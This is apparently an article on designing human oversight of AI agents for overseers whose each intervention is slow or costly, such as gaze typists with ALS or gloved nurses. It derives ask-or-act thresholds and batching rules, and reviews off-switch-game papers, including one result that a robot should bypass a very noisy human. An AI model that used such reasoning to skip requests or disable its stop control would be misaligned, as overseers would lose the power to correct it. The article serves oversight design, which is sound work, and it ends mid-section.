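# Human oversight of AI when each intervention is slow or physically costly

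## Background: what an intervention costs the overseer

In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 interdisciplinary seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues define human oversight of AI as a person monitoring a system and intervening, usually while it runs, to reduce risk sufficiently. They argue that the person must understand the situation, have self-control and fitting intentions, and have causal power over the system. Designers tend to supply that power as a button, assuming that pressing it takes a moment and no effort.

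Suppose an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks for someone) pauses for approval before reordering a patient's medication. An office worker could answer such a request with a click and return to work. But the request might go to the patient, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body, and who selects letters and buttons by looking at them. He has to stop writing, read the request with the same eyes that operate the screen, and hold his gaze on the right button without drifting onto the wrong one. Or it might go to a nurse who is changing a sterile dressing. The nurse can read it at a glance but has to take off a pair of gloves to answer, then put on new ones and find the place again.

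The patient and the nurse are both overseers here, and an intervention is any input they use to direct the agent. An overseer can intervene in four ways: approve a proposed action, correct it, veto it (cancel an announced action before it goes ahead) or stop the whole system. Approving, vetoing and stopping each take a single selection, whereas a correction may take a whole sentence. European law requires only part of this range. In the report by Langer and colleagues, the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explains that the EU's AI Act requires overseers of high-risk systems to be able to intervene in their operation, for instance by stopping them or overriding their output. Lauber-Rönsberg adds that the Act specifies little about technical design, which leaves open how quickly or easily a particular person must be able to intervene.

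How often an overseer must intervene depends on the default on silence, which is what the system does if the overseer gives no input. If silence means no, the overseer has to approve every action that should happen, whereas if silence means yes, the overseer only has to veto those that should not. With twenty proposed actions, one of them wrong, that is nineteen approvals against one veto, although the overseer has to read all twenty either way. Treating silence as a yes only saves effort if the overseer can respond in time. Someone who needs ten seconds to reach a button cannot veto an action that goes ahead after five.

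### The parts of the cost

The intervention cost is the time, physical effort, fatigue and lost attention that one intervention takes from the overseer. The overseer must first notice the request, which is easy for someone already looking at the screen but much harder for someone bent over a patient. They must then understand it, which is a surprisingly large part of the cost even for people who move very slowly. In *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users*, Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2024) timed a man with ALS who took 3.5 to 5 seconds for each key press. When a language model offered him up to five whole phrases, he took about 13 seconds to read them and pick one in scripted conversations and about 21 seconds in free ones, with a very wide spread. Choosing among single words took him 5 to 7 seconds. A wordy request can therefore take a slow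 typist longer to read than to answer.

Set-up is work that has to be done once per session of input, however many decisions the session covers. For the nurse, it means dealing with the gloves. People who use communication devices often need someone else's help with it. *Ability-based Keyboards for Augmentative and Alternative Communication* describes equipment that needs extensive set-up by a caregiver and frequent recalibration. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports on a man with ALS who uses a brain implant at home. He and his care partners put the daily set-up at about 20 minutes. He then used the system for nine and a half hours a day on average, so set-up was a small part of the total time. It would be nearly all of the time if he set up the system to give a single approval.

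The movement itself also takes time, and correcting mistakes adds more. In *A Wearable Multimodal Assistive Interface for Virtual Cursor Control in Stroke Survivors*, thirty stroke survivors tested a cursor controller, taking 3.5 seconds per operation and getting 87.5% of operations right. If each error takes one operation to undo and another to redo, and those can fail too, a person with accuracy *p* needs an average of 1/(2*p* − 1) operations per correct result. At 87.5% accuracy, that is 1.33 operations, or about 4.7 seconds. This assumes that errors can be undone, but a mistaken approval that sends a payment may not be reversible.

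Fatigue makes interventions later in the day harder than earlier ones. Finally, the overseer has to return to the interrupted task, which is probably hardest for the nurse, who has to remember which step of the dressing came next.

### Input methods and their speeds

People who cannot use a keyboard, mouse or touchscreen have a few alternatives, which are usually measured by typing speed. *Text Entry Rate Of Access Interfaces Used By People With Physical Impairments*, by Koester and Arthanat, pooled typing speeds from 39 studies.

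In switch scanning, software highlights the options one after another, and the person presses a switch, with whatever muscle still works reliably, when the right one lights up. The person spends most of the time waiting. With *k* options and a delay of *t* seconds on each, the right one comes up after *t*(*k* − 1)/2 seconds on average. At a delay of 1.5 seconds, the average wait is under a second for a yes-or-no question and about 22 seconds for thirty letters in a single line, though scanning keyboards commonly go row by row to shorten this. Twenty-two people who scanned letter by letter with one switch averaged 1.27 words per minute.

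Sip-and-puff devices turn sucking and blowing on a tube into switch signals. The best evidence on their performance comes from a comparison with a tongue-operated controller. In *The Tongue Enables Computer and Wheelchair Control* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2013), people with spinal cord injury did up to three times better with the tongue controller, even though they already knew sip-and-puff. Koester Performance Research's *Typing with a tongue computer interface* suggests using the breath for Morse code instead, for a person injured at the very top of the neck. The review by Koester and Arthanat includes one person who typed Morse with two switches, not necessarily by breath, at 12.4 words per minute. A single case is weak evidence, but it suggests that the coding scheme may matter as much as which muscle operates the switch.

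With head tracking, a person moves a cursor with their head and selects by clicking or holding still. Twenty people averaged 4.6 words per minute this way. Eye-gaze systems follow the eyes with a camera and select whatever the person looks at for a set time, called the dwell time. Because people also look at things to read them, a short dwell time causes unintended selections (researchers call this the Midas touch), while a long one slows every selection. *Writing with the Eyes* treats dwell time as the most critical setting and proposes starting at 0.6 seconds. The man with the brain implant, who also steers part of his system by gaze, uses 0.5 to 1 second. The two men Cai and colleagues studied typed at 4.05 and 8.1 words per minute on their ordinary gaze keyboards.

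Voice is faster for those who can speak clearly. In studies published between 2001 and 2015, fifty people averaged 15.4 words per minute, with a range from 3.5 to 32. Current speech recognition is presumably faster.

Brain–computer interfaces translate brain signals into text or cursor movements, and their speeds differ by a factor of more than eighty. The publicly available ones in the review averaged 0.66 words per minute in four people. The implant that Card and colleagues tested decodes attempted speech at 56 words per minute, which is faster than ordinary smartphone typing, which *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* puts at 36.

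The table converts these speeds into the time that a ten-word correction would take, leaving out set-up and reading.

| Input method | Words per minute | Ten-word correction | People measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implant decoding attempted speech | 56 | 11 s | 1 | Card and colleagues |
| Ordinary smartphone typing | 36 | 17 s | – | *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* |
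| Speech recognition | 15.4 | 39 s | 50 | Koester and Arthanat |
| Standard keyboard, people with physical impairments | 12.5 | 48 s | 164 | Koester and Arthanat |
| Eye-gaze dwell | 4.05 and 8.1 | 2 min 28 s and 1 min 14 s | 2 | Cai and colleagues |
| Head-controlled cursor | 4.6 | 2 min 11 s | 20 | Koester and Arthanat |
| One-switch scanning | 1.3 | 7 min 52 s | 22 | Koester and Arthanat |

Individual speeds vary widely around the averages, from 1.2 to 48 words per minute on the standard keyboard alone. Four people with ALS who had almost lost the use of their eyes were slower still, and could need up to ten minutes to spell one word with the system in *Auditory Electrooculogram-based Communication System for ALS Patients*.

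Typing speed is also a poor guide to how long it takes to approve, veto or stop, because each of these takes one selection. The time for a selection depends on the size of the button. The man with the implant selected by gaze at 2.59 bits per second on a grid of 36 large tiles, or about two seconds per correct selection. On a grid of 196 small tiles, his rate was 0.80 bits per second, or between nine and ten seconds per correct selection. An ordinary mouse is much faster. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for a mouse and 0.3 to 0.5 for a headband interface, though it used a somewhat different measure.

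Short interruptions add up when requests are frequent. *A Quantitative Analysis of Activities of Daily Living* (Petrich, Jin and colleagues, 2021) estimates from home sensors that people open or close doors, cabinets and drawers 94 times a day. If a helper robot asked the gaze typist before each one, and he took the same 13 seconds to read and choose, he would spend about 20 minutes a day on these requests alone.

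### How the cost changes within one person

The time and effort an intervention takes can vary for the same overseer. The man whom Card and colleagues followed can use a head-operated mouse at 6.3 words per minute before his care partners connect his implant in the morning. Once the implant is running, he communicates about nine times faster. Fatigue affected the system's accuracy, although the researchers did not measure fatigue systematically. He also found it less tiring to mouth words silently than to voice them, and his speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words per minute. Practice alone can also increase speed. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* describes another implant user, who types by imagining finger movements and went from 30–40 to 110 characters per minute while the decoder's design stayed the same.

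People without any lasting impairment experience something similar when their hands are full, gloved, wet or cold, which researchers call a situationally induced impairment. In *Investigating the Effect of Encumbrance on Gaze- and Touch-based Target Acquisition*, Namnakani, Williamson and colleagues (2025) had 24 people select targets on a phone while walking, with and without a 1.5 kg shopping bag in each hand. The bags slowed two-handed touch from 0.72 to 1.05 seconds per target. Gaze was slower throughout, at about 1.8 seconds, but with visual feedback the bags made no detectable difference to it. When participants pointed by gaze and confirmed with the thumb, they finished 87.5% of selections within the five-second limit without bags and 79% with them. At that rate, an overseer carrying bags who had five seconds to veto an action would miss about one veto in five.

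The choice of input method can matter more than the encumbrance. In *GazeTune* (Kim, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), 20 people dragged objects in a headset while walking on a treadmill. They made errors in 37% of trials when they used gaze and a finger pinch, a standard control for such headsets, and in 4% when they corrected their gaze by touching a smartwatch. An interface that works well at a desk may be close to useless for an overseer on a ward round.

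### Seconds, inputs and workload

Researchers measure an intervention's burden on the overseer in several ways, which do not always give the same result. The most obvious is time in seconds. Another is the number of inputs, which is closer to physical effort because each one may hurt or tire the overseer. *Fast and Flexible Selection with a Single Switch*, for example, counts clicks per character alongside speed and errors.

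The third is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate a task for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers often average the six ratings into one score, but the separate scales are more useful here because they distinguish physical effort from cognitive workload. The shopping-bag experiment shows why ratings are useful in addition to timings. The bags added only a fifth to a third of a second to each touch, yet people rated the workload of touch as significantly higher, and with their hands full they preferred gaze even though it was slower.

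The distinction between physical and cognitive effort matters in practice, as a study by Cai and colleagues shows. Their software lets people type only the first letters of each word and choose from phrases suggested by a language model, so they press fewer keys but read more. Nineteen people typing by touch saved many keystrokes but were not significantly faster overall, because reading the options took up the time they had saved. The gaze typist in the laboratory normally spent nearly 15 seconds per word on key presses. The new software's extra steps took him about 5 seconds per word but saved him more than that in key presses, and he became 61% faster in scripted conversations. He was only one man, with 4.1 hours of practice, but the results suggest that an interface requiring more reading and fewer key presses would help the patient with ALS and could easily make things worse for the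 nurse.

### Busy overseers and overseers with motor impairments

The physical movement is a minor part of the burden on the nurse. In *Assessing the Usability of Six Data Entry Mobile Interfaces for Caregivers*, a group made up mostly of care staff needed 2.8 to 4.3 seconds to enter a vital sign on a numeric keypad. The nurse also has to shift attention, deal with gloves and get back into the procedure, and much of this burden depends on when the request arrives. Ten minutes later, the same question may take almost no effort, or a colleague may be free to answer it. Remote operators and people who supervise many agents at once are in a similar position, at least when the decision can wait.

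A person with a severe motor impairment has fewer ways to avoid the effort of intervening. That effort varies with fatigue and equipment, but intervening is never as easy as a click, and handing the decision to a carer gives up some of the independence the system was supposed to provide. For both groups, each request uses something they have little of, so both need some rule for when a request is worth making.

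The law treats them differently too. Lauber-Rönsberg notes that under the AI Act, an organisation that deploys a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The Act does not require private end users to carry out oversight. A hospital must therefore give some support to a nurse who supervises such a system, while a man at home who supervises his own agent by gaze has only the features the manufacturer built in.

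## Theory: when a request is worth the overseer's effort

Suppose the agent is about to reorder the patient's medication and can either go ahead or ask him first. The better choice depends on four quantities: the chance *p* that the action is wrong, the loss *L* if a wrong action goes ahead, the chance *h* that the overseer catches the error when asked, and the intervention cost *c*. *L* and *c* need a common unit, and seconds of the overseer's time work for simple examples, although there is no obvious way to convert pain or fatigue into seconds.

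### The ask-or-act rule

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, the overseer pays *c* whether or not anything was wrong, and an error still slips through with probability *p*(1 − *h*). The expected total is then *c* + *p*(1 − *h*)*L*. Asking is therefore the better choice when

*p* > *c*/(*hL*).

The right-hand side is the deferral threshold, the chance of error above which the system asks instead of acting. If a wrong reorder takes 100 seconds to sort out, the overseer catches nine errors in ten, and answering a request takes 2 seconds, the threshold is 2/(0.9 × 100), or about 2.2%, so the system should ask about any reorder more likely than that to be wrong.

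This version assumes that the overseer never vetoes a good action, which is optimistic for someone who selects by gaze. If the overseer vetoes a good action with probability *f*, and each mistaken veto causes a loss of *M*, the threshold becomes (*c* + *fM*)/(*hL* + *fM*). In the example, a 5% rate of mistaken vetoes, each losing 40 seconds, nearly doubles the threshold, to 4.3%.

The core of the rule is more than fifty years old. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best policy for a pattern-recognition system that may reject a case, that is, decline to classify it. In the cost-based form given in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the system rejects a case when the expected loss from classifying it exceeds a fixed reject cost. This is the ask-or-act rule with *h* = 1, because the reject cost is the same whatever the human then does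 with the case. Later research on "learning to defer" also estimates how likely the human is to be right, instead of fixing *h* at 1.

Chow's rule depends on an accurate estimate of *p*. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are off. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which worked better on remote-sensing images. An AI agent could likewise have one threshold for payments and another for calendar entries, each based on the agent's record with that kind of action.

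### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) also considers the option of doing nothing. Horvitz's test system, LookOut, estimated from the text of an email how likely the user was to want to schedule something, then opened the calendar, asked the user, or did nothing. The expected value of each option is linear in that probability, and the system picks the option with the highest value. It does nothing when the user probably does not want the service, acts when the user almost certainly does, and asks in between, so there are two thresholds instead of one.

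Both thresholds can change with circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm to a user who is concentrating on another task, so the system should be surer before it acts. A rushed user loses more when the system fails to provide a useful service, so the system should act more readily. Users could also set the two thresholds themselves. LookOut made its questions easy to answer or ignore. In the hands-free mode a user could say "sure" or "go away", and if the user gave no answer, the question disappeared after a while and LookOut took no action.

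In the notation above, suppose the overseer always answers correctly and *M* is the loss when a useful action does not happen. The system should act if *p* is below *c*/*L*, do nothing if *p* is above 1 − *c*/*M*, and ask in between. If *L* is 100 seconds, *M* is 40 seconds and an answer takes 2 seconds, asking is worthwhile when *p* is between 2% and 95%. If an answer takes 20 seconds, the range shrinks to between 20% and 50%. The two thresholds meet at about 29 seconds, and beyond that the system never asks, so it would stop consulting the people who find it hardest to answer.

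### When repairs are slow too

That result depends on treating the losses as fixed, and for a slow overseer they are not. Someone has to repair the error, and if that is the same person using the same switch or gaze keyboard, every step of the repair is slow too. Let *F* be the part of the loss that does not depend on the overseer's speed, such as a wasted delivery, and let *k* be the number of inputs that a repair needs. Then *L* = *F* + *kc*, and the deferral threshold is

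*c*/(*h*(*F* + *kc*)).

As *c* grows, this threshold levels off at 1/(*hk*). The table compares it with the threshold for a fixed loss, using *F* = 60 seconds, *k* = 20 and *h* = 0.9. The fixed loss is 100 seconds, so that the two thresholds are equal for an overseer who needs 2 seconds per input.

| Intervention cost | Threshold with a fixed loss | Threshold with slow repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 2.2% | 2.2% |
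| 10 s | 11% | 4.3% |
| 30 s | 33% | 5.1% |
| 90 s | 100% (never ask) | 5.4% |
| No limit | Never ask | 5.6% |

Between 2 and 30 seconds, the fixed-loss threshold rises fifteenfold, while the corrected one slightly more than doubles. Once every input is slow, the fixed loss hardly matters, and the choice is mainly between one input now and a small chance of twenty later. Horvitz's upper threshold behaves similarly. If the overseer has to do by hand whatever the system leaves undone, and that takes ten inputs, then *M* = 10*c* and the system should ask until *p* reaches 90%, however slow the overseer is.

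So a slow overseer should get nearly as many requests as a fast one, even though each takes fifteen times as long. This suggests that designers will gain more by reducing the effort that answers and repairs take than by raising the threshold. One of Horvitz's principles is that an unsure system should do less but do it correctly, which reduces the need for laborious undoing. When LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. This makes *k* smaller in the formula.

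The levelling-off depends on every input taking the same time. It fails when most of the time goes on set-up, which the overseer does once for the whole repair. Suppose the nurse needs 28 seconds to deal with gloves and then 2 seconds per input. A single approval takes 30 seconds, the same as for a very slow gaze typist, but a twenty-input repair takes only 68 seconds instead of the typist's 600. The nurse's threshold is 26%, compared with 5.1% for the typist. The two overseers should therefore get very different numbers of requests, even though a single approval takes them equally long. It also makes more sense for the nurse to save up several approvals and answer them in one batch.

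The formula also assumes that a veto is enough, but often the overseer has to enter the right action as well. If that takes *m* inputs, the request saves only *k* − *m* inputs, and the threshold levels off at 1/(*h*(*k* − *m*)) instead. With *m* = 10, the threshold at 30 seconds per input is 9.3%. If correcting the action beforehand takes as many inputs as repairing it afterwards, asking saves only the fixed loss, and the threshold rises in proportion to *c* again. This happens with a garbled message, which the patient has to retype either way, so asking only keeps the wrong version from being sent first.

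*F* accounts for most of the harm from an error that nobody can repair. If a mistaken payment does harm worth 6,000 seconds, the threshold is 0.04% at 2 seconds per input and 0.5% at 30 seconds. The threshold rises almost in proportion to the time per input but stays so low that the agent should ask about nearly every payment.

Two inputs to the formula are hard to know in practice. The chance *h* may fall when checking takes effort, which pushes the threshold up. Someone also has to estimate *c* for each overseer. One assistive feeding robot uses a learned estimate of how much each question burdens its user, rather than a number the designers picked.

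### The off-switch game with a cost

The same trade-off appears in research on whether an AI system would let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that aims to maximise a human's benefit but is uncertain how much a proposed action is worth to her. This value, *U*, is negative for harmful actions. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth zero), or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

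A rational human allows the action when *U* is positive and blocks it when *U* is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)], the average of *U* with every negative value replaced by zero. Deciding alone is worth max(E[*U*], 0), because the robot can only go by the average. Waiting is never worth less than deciding alone, and is worth more if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a theorem in decision theory that free information never has negative expected value.

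The human's answer is free in their model. If it costs *c*, waiting pays only when

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0) > *c*.

If *U* is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the left-hand side equals σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. The table gives some values in the same units as *U*.

| Mean of *U* | Standard deviation | Chance that the action is harmful | Highest cost worth paying |
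|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 0.08 |
| 1 | 2 | 31% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 4 | 40% | 1.15 |
| 0 | 2 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 2 | 7% | 0.06 |

For a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the action is harmful 31% of the time, with an average harm of 1.28 when it is. Multiplying the two gives 0.40, so this is the ask-or-act rule with *h* = 1. The game extends that rule to actions whose value is a matter of degree. The result depends heavily on the spread, since doubling the standard deviation from 2 to 4 nearly triples the effort a request is worth, although the average value of the action has not changed.

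A system should not exaggerate its uncertainty as a precaution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective. When answering takes time or physical effort, an underconfident agent also tires its overseer.

They also model a human who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. With a moderate amount of noise, she lets through 27% of actions that would do one unit of harm and blocks 27% of those that would do one unit of good. The most effort worth spending on a request in the main example then falls from 0.40 to 0.21. With enough noise it becomes negative, meaning the robot should bypass her even if answering took no effort. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They add that this would not apply to an adult with a physical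 disability, because the toddler's problem is limited reasoning.

In their terms, a motor impairment should count as a higher *c*, not as poor judgement. In practice, the system can't easily tell an accidental selection from a bad decision. If it mistook the stroke survivors' 12.5% of failed cursor operations for bad judgement, it would have a reason to consult them less. A confirmation step is probably the better remedy. If the system asked for each yes or no twice, and started again whenever the two selections differed, it would record 98% of answers correctly, provided the errors were independent. Each answer would take about 2.6 selections on average, so this is only worthwhile when a lot is at stake.

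#### Later versions of the game

Several papers have relaxed the assumptions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off-switch enabled only if it is uncertain about her preferences. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that even with a rational human, acting without asking can be the best choice if each side has information the other lacks. In its main example, an assistant has code for deleting files and knows which versions of an operating system the code runs on, but only the user knows whether the older or newer version is installed. If the assistant always waits for permission, the best reply for a user with the older version is to refuse every time, which also blocks code that would have worked.

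Asking about everything can also make each request less useful, apart from the effort it takes. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI chooses between acting and asking while a human chooses between trusting and overseeing. The original off-switch game is the special case in which the human always oversees and can only permit the action or shut the system down. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) assigns one cost to asking and another to overseeing. When the AI asks only about doubtful proposals, the human can infer from a request that something may be wrong. When it asks about good proposals too, she can no longer tell the good ones from the doubtful ones. She then either lets everything through, which wastes the extra requests, or shuts down good proposals along with bad ones and incurs more oversight costs.

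The effort of intervening can justify skipping a request, but it doesn't justify removing the stop control. Acting without asking and disabling the switch are the same move in the off-switch game, whereas in a real system they are separate, and a stop control takes effort only when the overseer uses it. The overseer should still be able to halt an action that the system started without asking.

### A limited number of requests

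So far the overseer has been willing to answer any number of requests, as long as each is worth the effort. An overseer might prefer to fix the number at, say, ten a day. If the system had a list of the day's actions in advance, it would rank them by *phL*, the expected loss that a request prevents, and ask about the top ten. The ask-or-act rule would pick the same ten if the designers set *c* between the tenth and eleventh values of *phL*.

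Charusaie and Samadi (2024) proved a general version of this in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*. Their result covers classifiers that may hand at most a set share of cases to a human. The best rule hands over a case when the human's chance of being right exceeds the classifier's by more than a constant, which is larger when the permitted share is smaller.

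A fixed penalty per request can miss the budget badly, partly because many actions can carry the same risk. Suppose thirty of the day's actions are routine reorders with the same risk, and the budget is ten requests. Any penalty below the value of checking a reorder makes the system ask about all thirty, and any penalty above it makes the system ask about none. Charusaie and Samadi deal with this by randomising among tied cases, so here the system would ask about each reorder with a probability of one in three. They show that without randomisation, finding the exact best rule is NP-hard in general, because it amounts to packing items of different sizes into a limited space. Their experiments tested fairness constraints rather than request budgets, so it is still unknown how well the method would keep a person's workload steady. An overseer might also find it strange that the agent asks about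 one reorder and not the next.

Another reason is that experts' availability changes. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) argue that a constant cost per expert does not suit a real workplace, where people work different shifts and take days off. Their system, DeCCaF, sets a hard limit on how many cases each person gets per period, and the limit can change without retraining. One model estimates how likely each expert is to be right about each case. A solver then looks for the assignment that maximizes the expected number of correct decisions within everyone's limit.

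In tests on bank-account applications with nine simulated fraud analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. But the main set-up gave the classifier and each analyst a tenth of the cases, so humans always handled about 90%. The result is therefore evidence about who should get which case, but not about whether to ask a human at all. DeCCaF also needs all of a period's cases before it can assign any, so an agent in the middle of a task would have to hold its requests back.

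### An overseer who tires

With a daily budget, the tenth request counts the same as the first. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) instead assume that each case a person handles changes how well they handle the next. Their system, FALCON, uses a fatigue curve with a short warm-up followed by an S-shaped decline. On one of their example curves, applied to a session of 200 cases, the expert's accuracy starts at 90% and peaks at 100% after ten cases. It falls to 85% by the 75th case the expert handles and 72% by the 100th.

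Each request affects later ones, so FALCON treats the session as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard model for a series of decisions in which each changes the situation for the next and some total has to stay within limits. The situation consists of the current case and the number of cases the human has handled so far. The system earns a point for each correct final answer and has to keep the human's share of the work between a lower and an upper limit. During training, one multiplier penalizes each request and grows whenever the human's share exceeds the upper limit, and another rewards requests when the share falls below the lower one. The system finds these multipliers, which are the implied price from the previous section, by trial and error. The limits hold for the average session, so the human's share could still exceed the upper limit on a bad day.

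Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four other methods on four sets of images. They scored each method by its accuracy averaged over every possible division of work, from all human to all AI. FALCON came first on all four, by 0.9 to 3.0 points. On one of the sets they also varied how quickly the expert tired, and trained every method on the same fatigue pattern that it would meet in the test:

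| Fatigue pattern | FALCON | Best other method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained high performance | 79.6 | 78.8 | 0.8 |
| Normal fatigue | 76.9 | 73.1 | 3.8 |
| Rapid fatigue | 72.4 | 67.4 | 5.0 |

The pattern makes sense, since tracking fatigue should help most when there is a lot of it. But no human took part. Zhang and colleagues generated the expert's answers from the same kind of curve that FALCON learns to exploit, a limitation they acknowledge. The most realistic curve came from an older study of radiologists reading mammograms, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON did best with that curve too, but the answers were still simulated. The model also makes every case equally tiring and allows no recovery within a session. The score weights all divisions of work equally, including those in which the human handles most of the cases, which would be infeasible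 for someone who answers by gaze.

FALCON treats fatigue as a loss of accuracy. For the patient with ALS, fatigue may show up at least as much in slower and more painful input, which has a different effect on when to ask. Suppose his first input of the day takes 10 seconds and each input adds 0.05 seconds to every later one. If he makes 200 inputs in a day, the last takes about 20 seconds. An extra input adds about 20 seconds to his day whenever he makes it, because an earlier input is quicker but slows down more of what he does afterwards, including his own writing. With steady fatigue and no rest, then, there is no reason to raise the threshold towards the evening. A nap would change this, because inputs before it would no longer slow down those after it.

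### An overseer with a queue

Remote operators and people who supervise many agents also receive new requests while they are still answering earlier ones. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a setting in which a language model answers a stream of questions and can refer any of them to a pool of human experts. The paper assigns a penalty to each wrong answer, each referral, and each round that a question waits in the queue.

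The best policy is again a threshold. The system refers a question when the expected penalty for an error exceeds the added penalty for deferral, which covers the review itself and all the extra waiting that one more question will cause. In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.25 for a referral and 0.03 for each round of waiting, and the experts clear a question in 35% of rounds. If waiting carried no penalty, the system should refer any answer with more than a 25% chance of being wrong. With waiting included, the threshold is never below 31%, even when the queue is empty. It is 65% when four questions are already waiting in the final round, so an answer worth checking when the queue is short may not be worth checking when it is long.

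This may be acceptable for exam questions. It is more worrying for a remote operator, because a period may be busy because something has gone wrong, and the system would then let more errors through at the worst time. The model rules this out by assuming that errors arrive at a constant rate. It also assumes that the experts are always right, however long the queue.

*p* is also unknown at the start, and the system can only learn it by asking the expert. If the system accepts its own answer, it gets no feedback on whether that answer was correct. After a few early lucky successes, it may therefore stop asking about a whole class of questions and never correct its mistake. Saketos and colleagues propose an algorithm, KL-PBD, that avoids this by using a cautious estimate of the system's accuracy. The estimate rises towards the true value as expert answers come in, so the system asks more at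 the beginning and less later. They prove that the extra loss from having to learn *p* grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, as long as no confidence level has an accuracy very close to the threshold.

Their experiments also show what happens when a system relies on its own confidence. They had two small language models answer each question twenty times and used the level of agreement as a confidence score. On medical exam questions, the score was nearly useless. Even when all twenty answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A policy that treated the score as accurate incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of KL-PBD. Stronger models will make fewer errors, but the ask-or-act rule fails in the same way for any system that is wrong more often than it estimates.

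But learning *p* takes many answers. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) trains a deferral rule by consulting at most one expert per training example, and matches the usual accuracy with less than 40% of the usual queries. It limits queries only during training. The main experiments by Saketos and colleagues ran for 100,000 questions, of which the experts could review up to 35,000. An overseer who answers ten requests a day would need almost ten years to answer 35,000, so an agent for the patient would have to learn its error rates mostly from other people.

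## Theory and a test: bundling approvals and placing checkpoints

The ask-or-act rule picks the actions that warrant a request, but the system still has to choose when to send each request. If it sends several in a batch, the overseer has to set up only once, but every request except the last has to wait. Freight companies face the same choice. *Analytical Results on the Service Performance of Stochastic Clearing Systems* (2019) notes that dispatching orders one by one is uneconomical because each shipment has a fixed cost.

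### The best batch size

Let *S* be the set-up cost in seconds, *r* the number of requests that arrive per minute, and *d* the cost of keeping one request waiting for a minute, also in seconds of the overseer's time. Suppose the system releases a batch as soon as it holds *b* requests. Each request then carries *S*/*b* of the set-up cost. The first one waits for *b* − 1 others, which takes (*b* − 1)/*r* minutes, and the last does not wait at all, so the average wait is (*b* − 1)/(2*r*). Reading and answering take another *a* seconds per request, whatever the size of the batch. The cost per request is therefore

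*S*/*b* + *d*(*b* − 1)/(2*r*) + *a*.

A larger batch lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is smallest where its derivative, −*S*/*b*² + *d*/(2*r*), equals zero, which gives

*b* = √(2*rS*/*d*).

In 1913, the production engineer Ford Harris derived the same square root for how much stock to order at a time. An agent's requests arrive irregularly, but *Stochastic Clearing Systems with Multiple Input Processes* (2019) derives the same average wait for items that arrive randomly at a steady average rate.

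Suppose a request arrives every two minutes on average (*r* = 0.5) and each minute of waiting counts as 1.25 seconds. The best batch size is then 2 requests if set-up takes 5 seconds and 8 if it takes 80 seconds. The table gives the seconds counted per request, leaving out the constant *a*.

| Batch size | Set-up of 5 s | Set-up of 80 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 s | 80.0 s |
| 2 | 3.8 s | 41.3 s |
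| 4 | 5.0 s | 23.8 s |
| 8 | 9.4 s | 18.8 s |
| 16 | 19.1 s | 23.8 s |

A set-up sixteen times as long makes the best batch only four times as large. The exact batch size matters little, which helps because nobody is likely to know *d* precisely. With the long set-up, batches of 4 or 16 add 5 seconds per request compared with batches of 8, whereas asking one by one adds over a minute.

The constant *a* has no effect on the best batch size, so slow answers alone are no reason to batch. A gaze typist who needs 30 seconds for every answer but has no set-up time gains nothing from batching. The nurse, with 28 seconds of set-up time, should get about five requests at a time. In practice the gaze typist has some set-up time too, because he has to stop in the middle of a sentence and then remember where he was.

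The formula also treats *S* as fixed, but it falls to almost nothing when the overseer is already free to respond for some other reason. If the nurse has just taken the gloves off between patients, the system should send any approval requests it is holding.

A fixed schedule is a little less efficient but more predictable. With the 80-second set-up, the best interval is 16 minutes. Requests then wait 8 minutes on average instead of 7, and set-up time and weighted waiting time together come to 20 seconds per request instead of 18.8. Many overseers would probably accept that to know when the next batch will come, though this needs testing in experiments like those researchers have run with phone notifications.

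### Requests that do not belong in a batch

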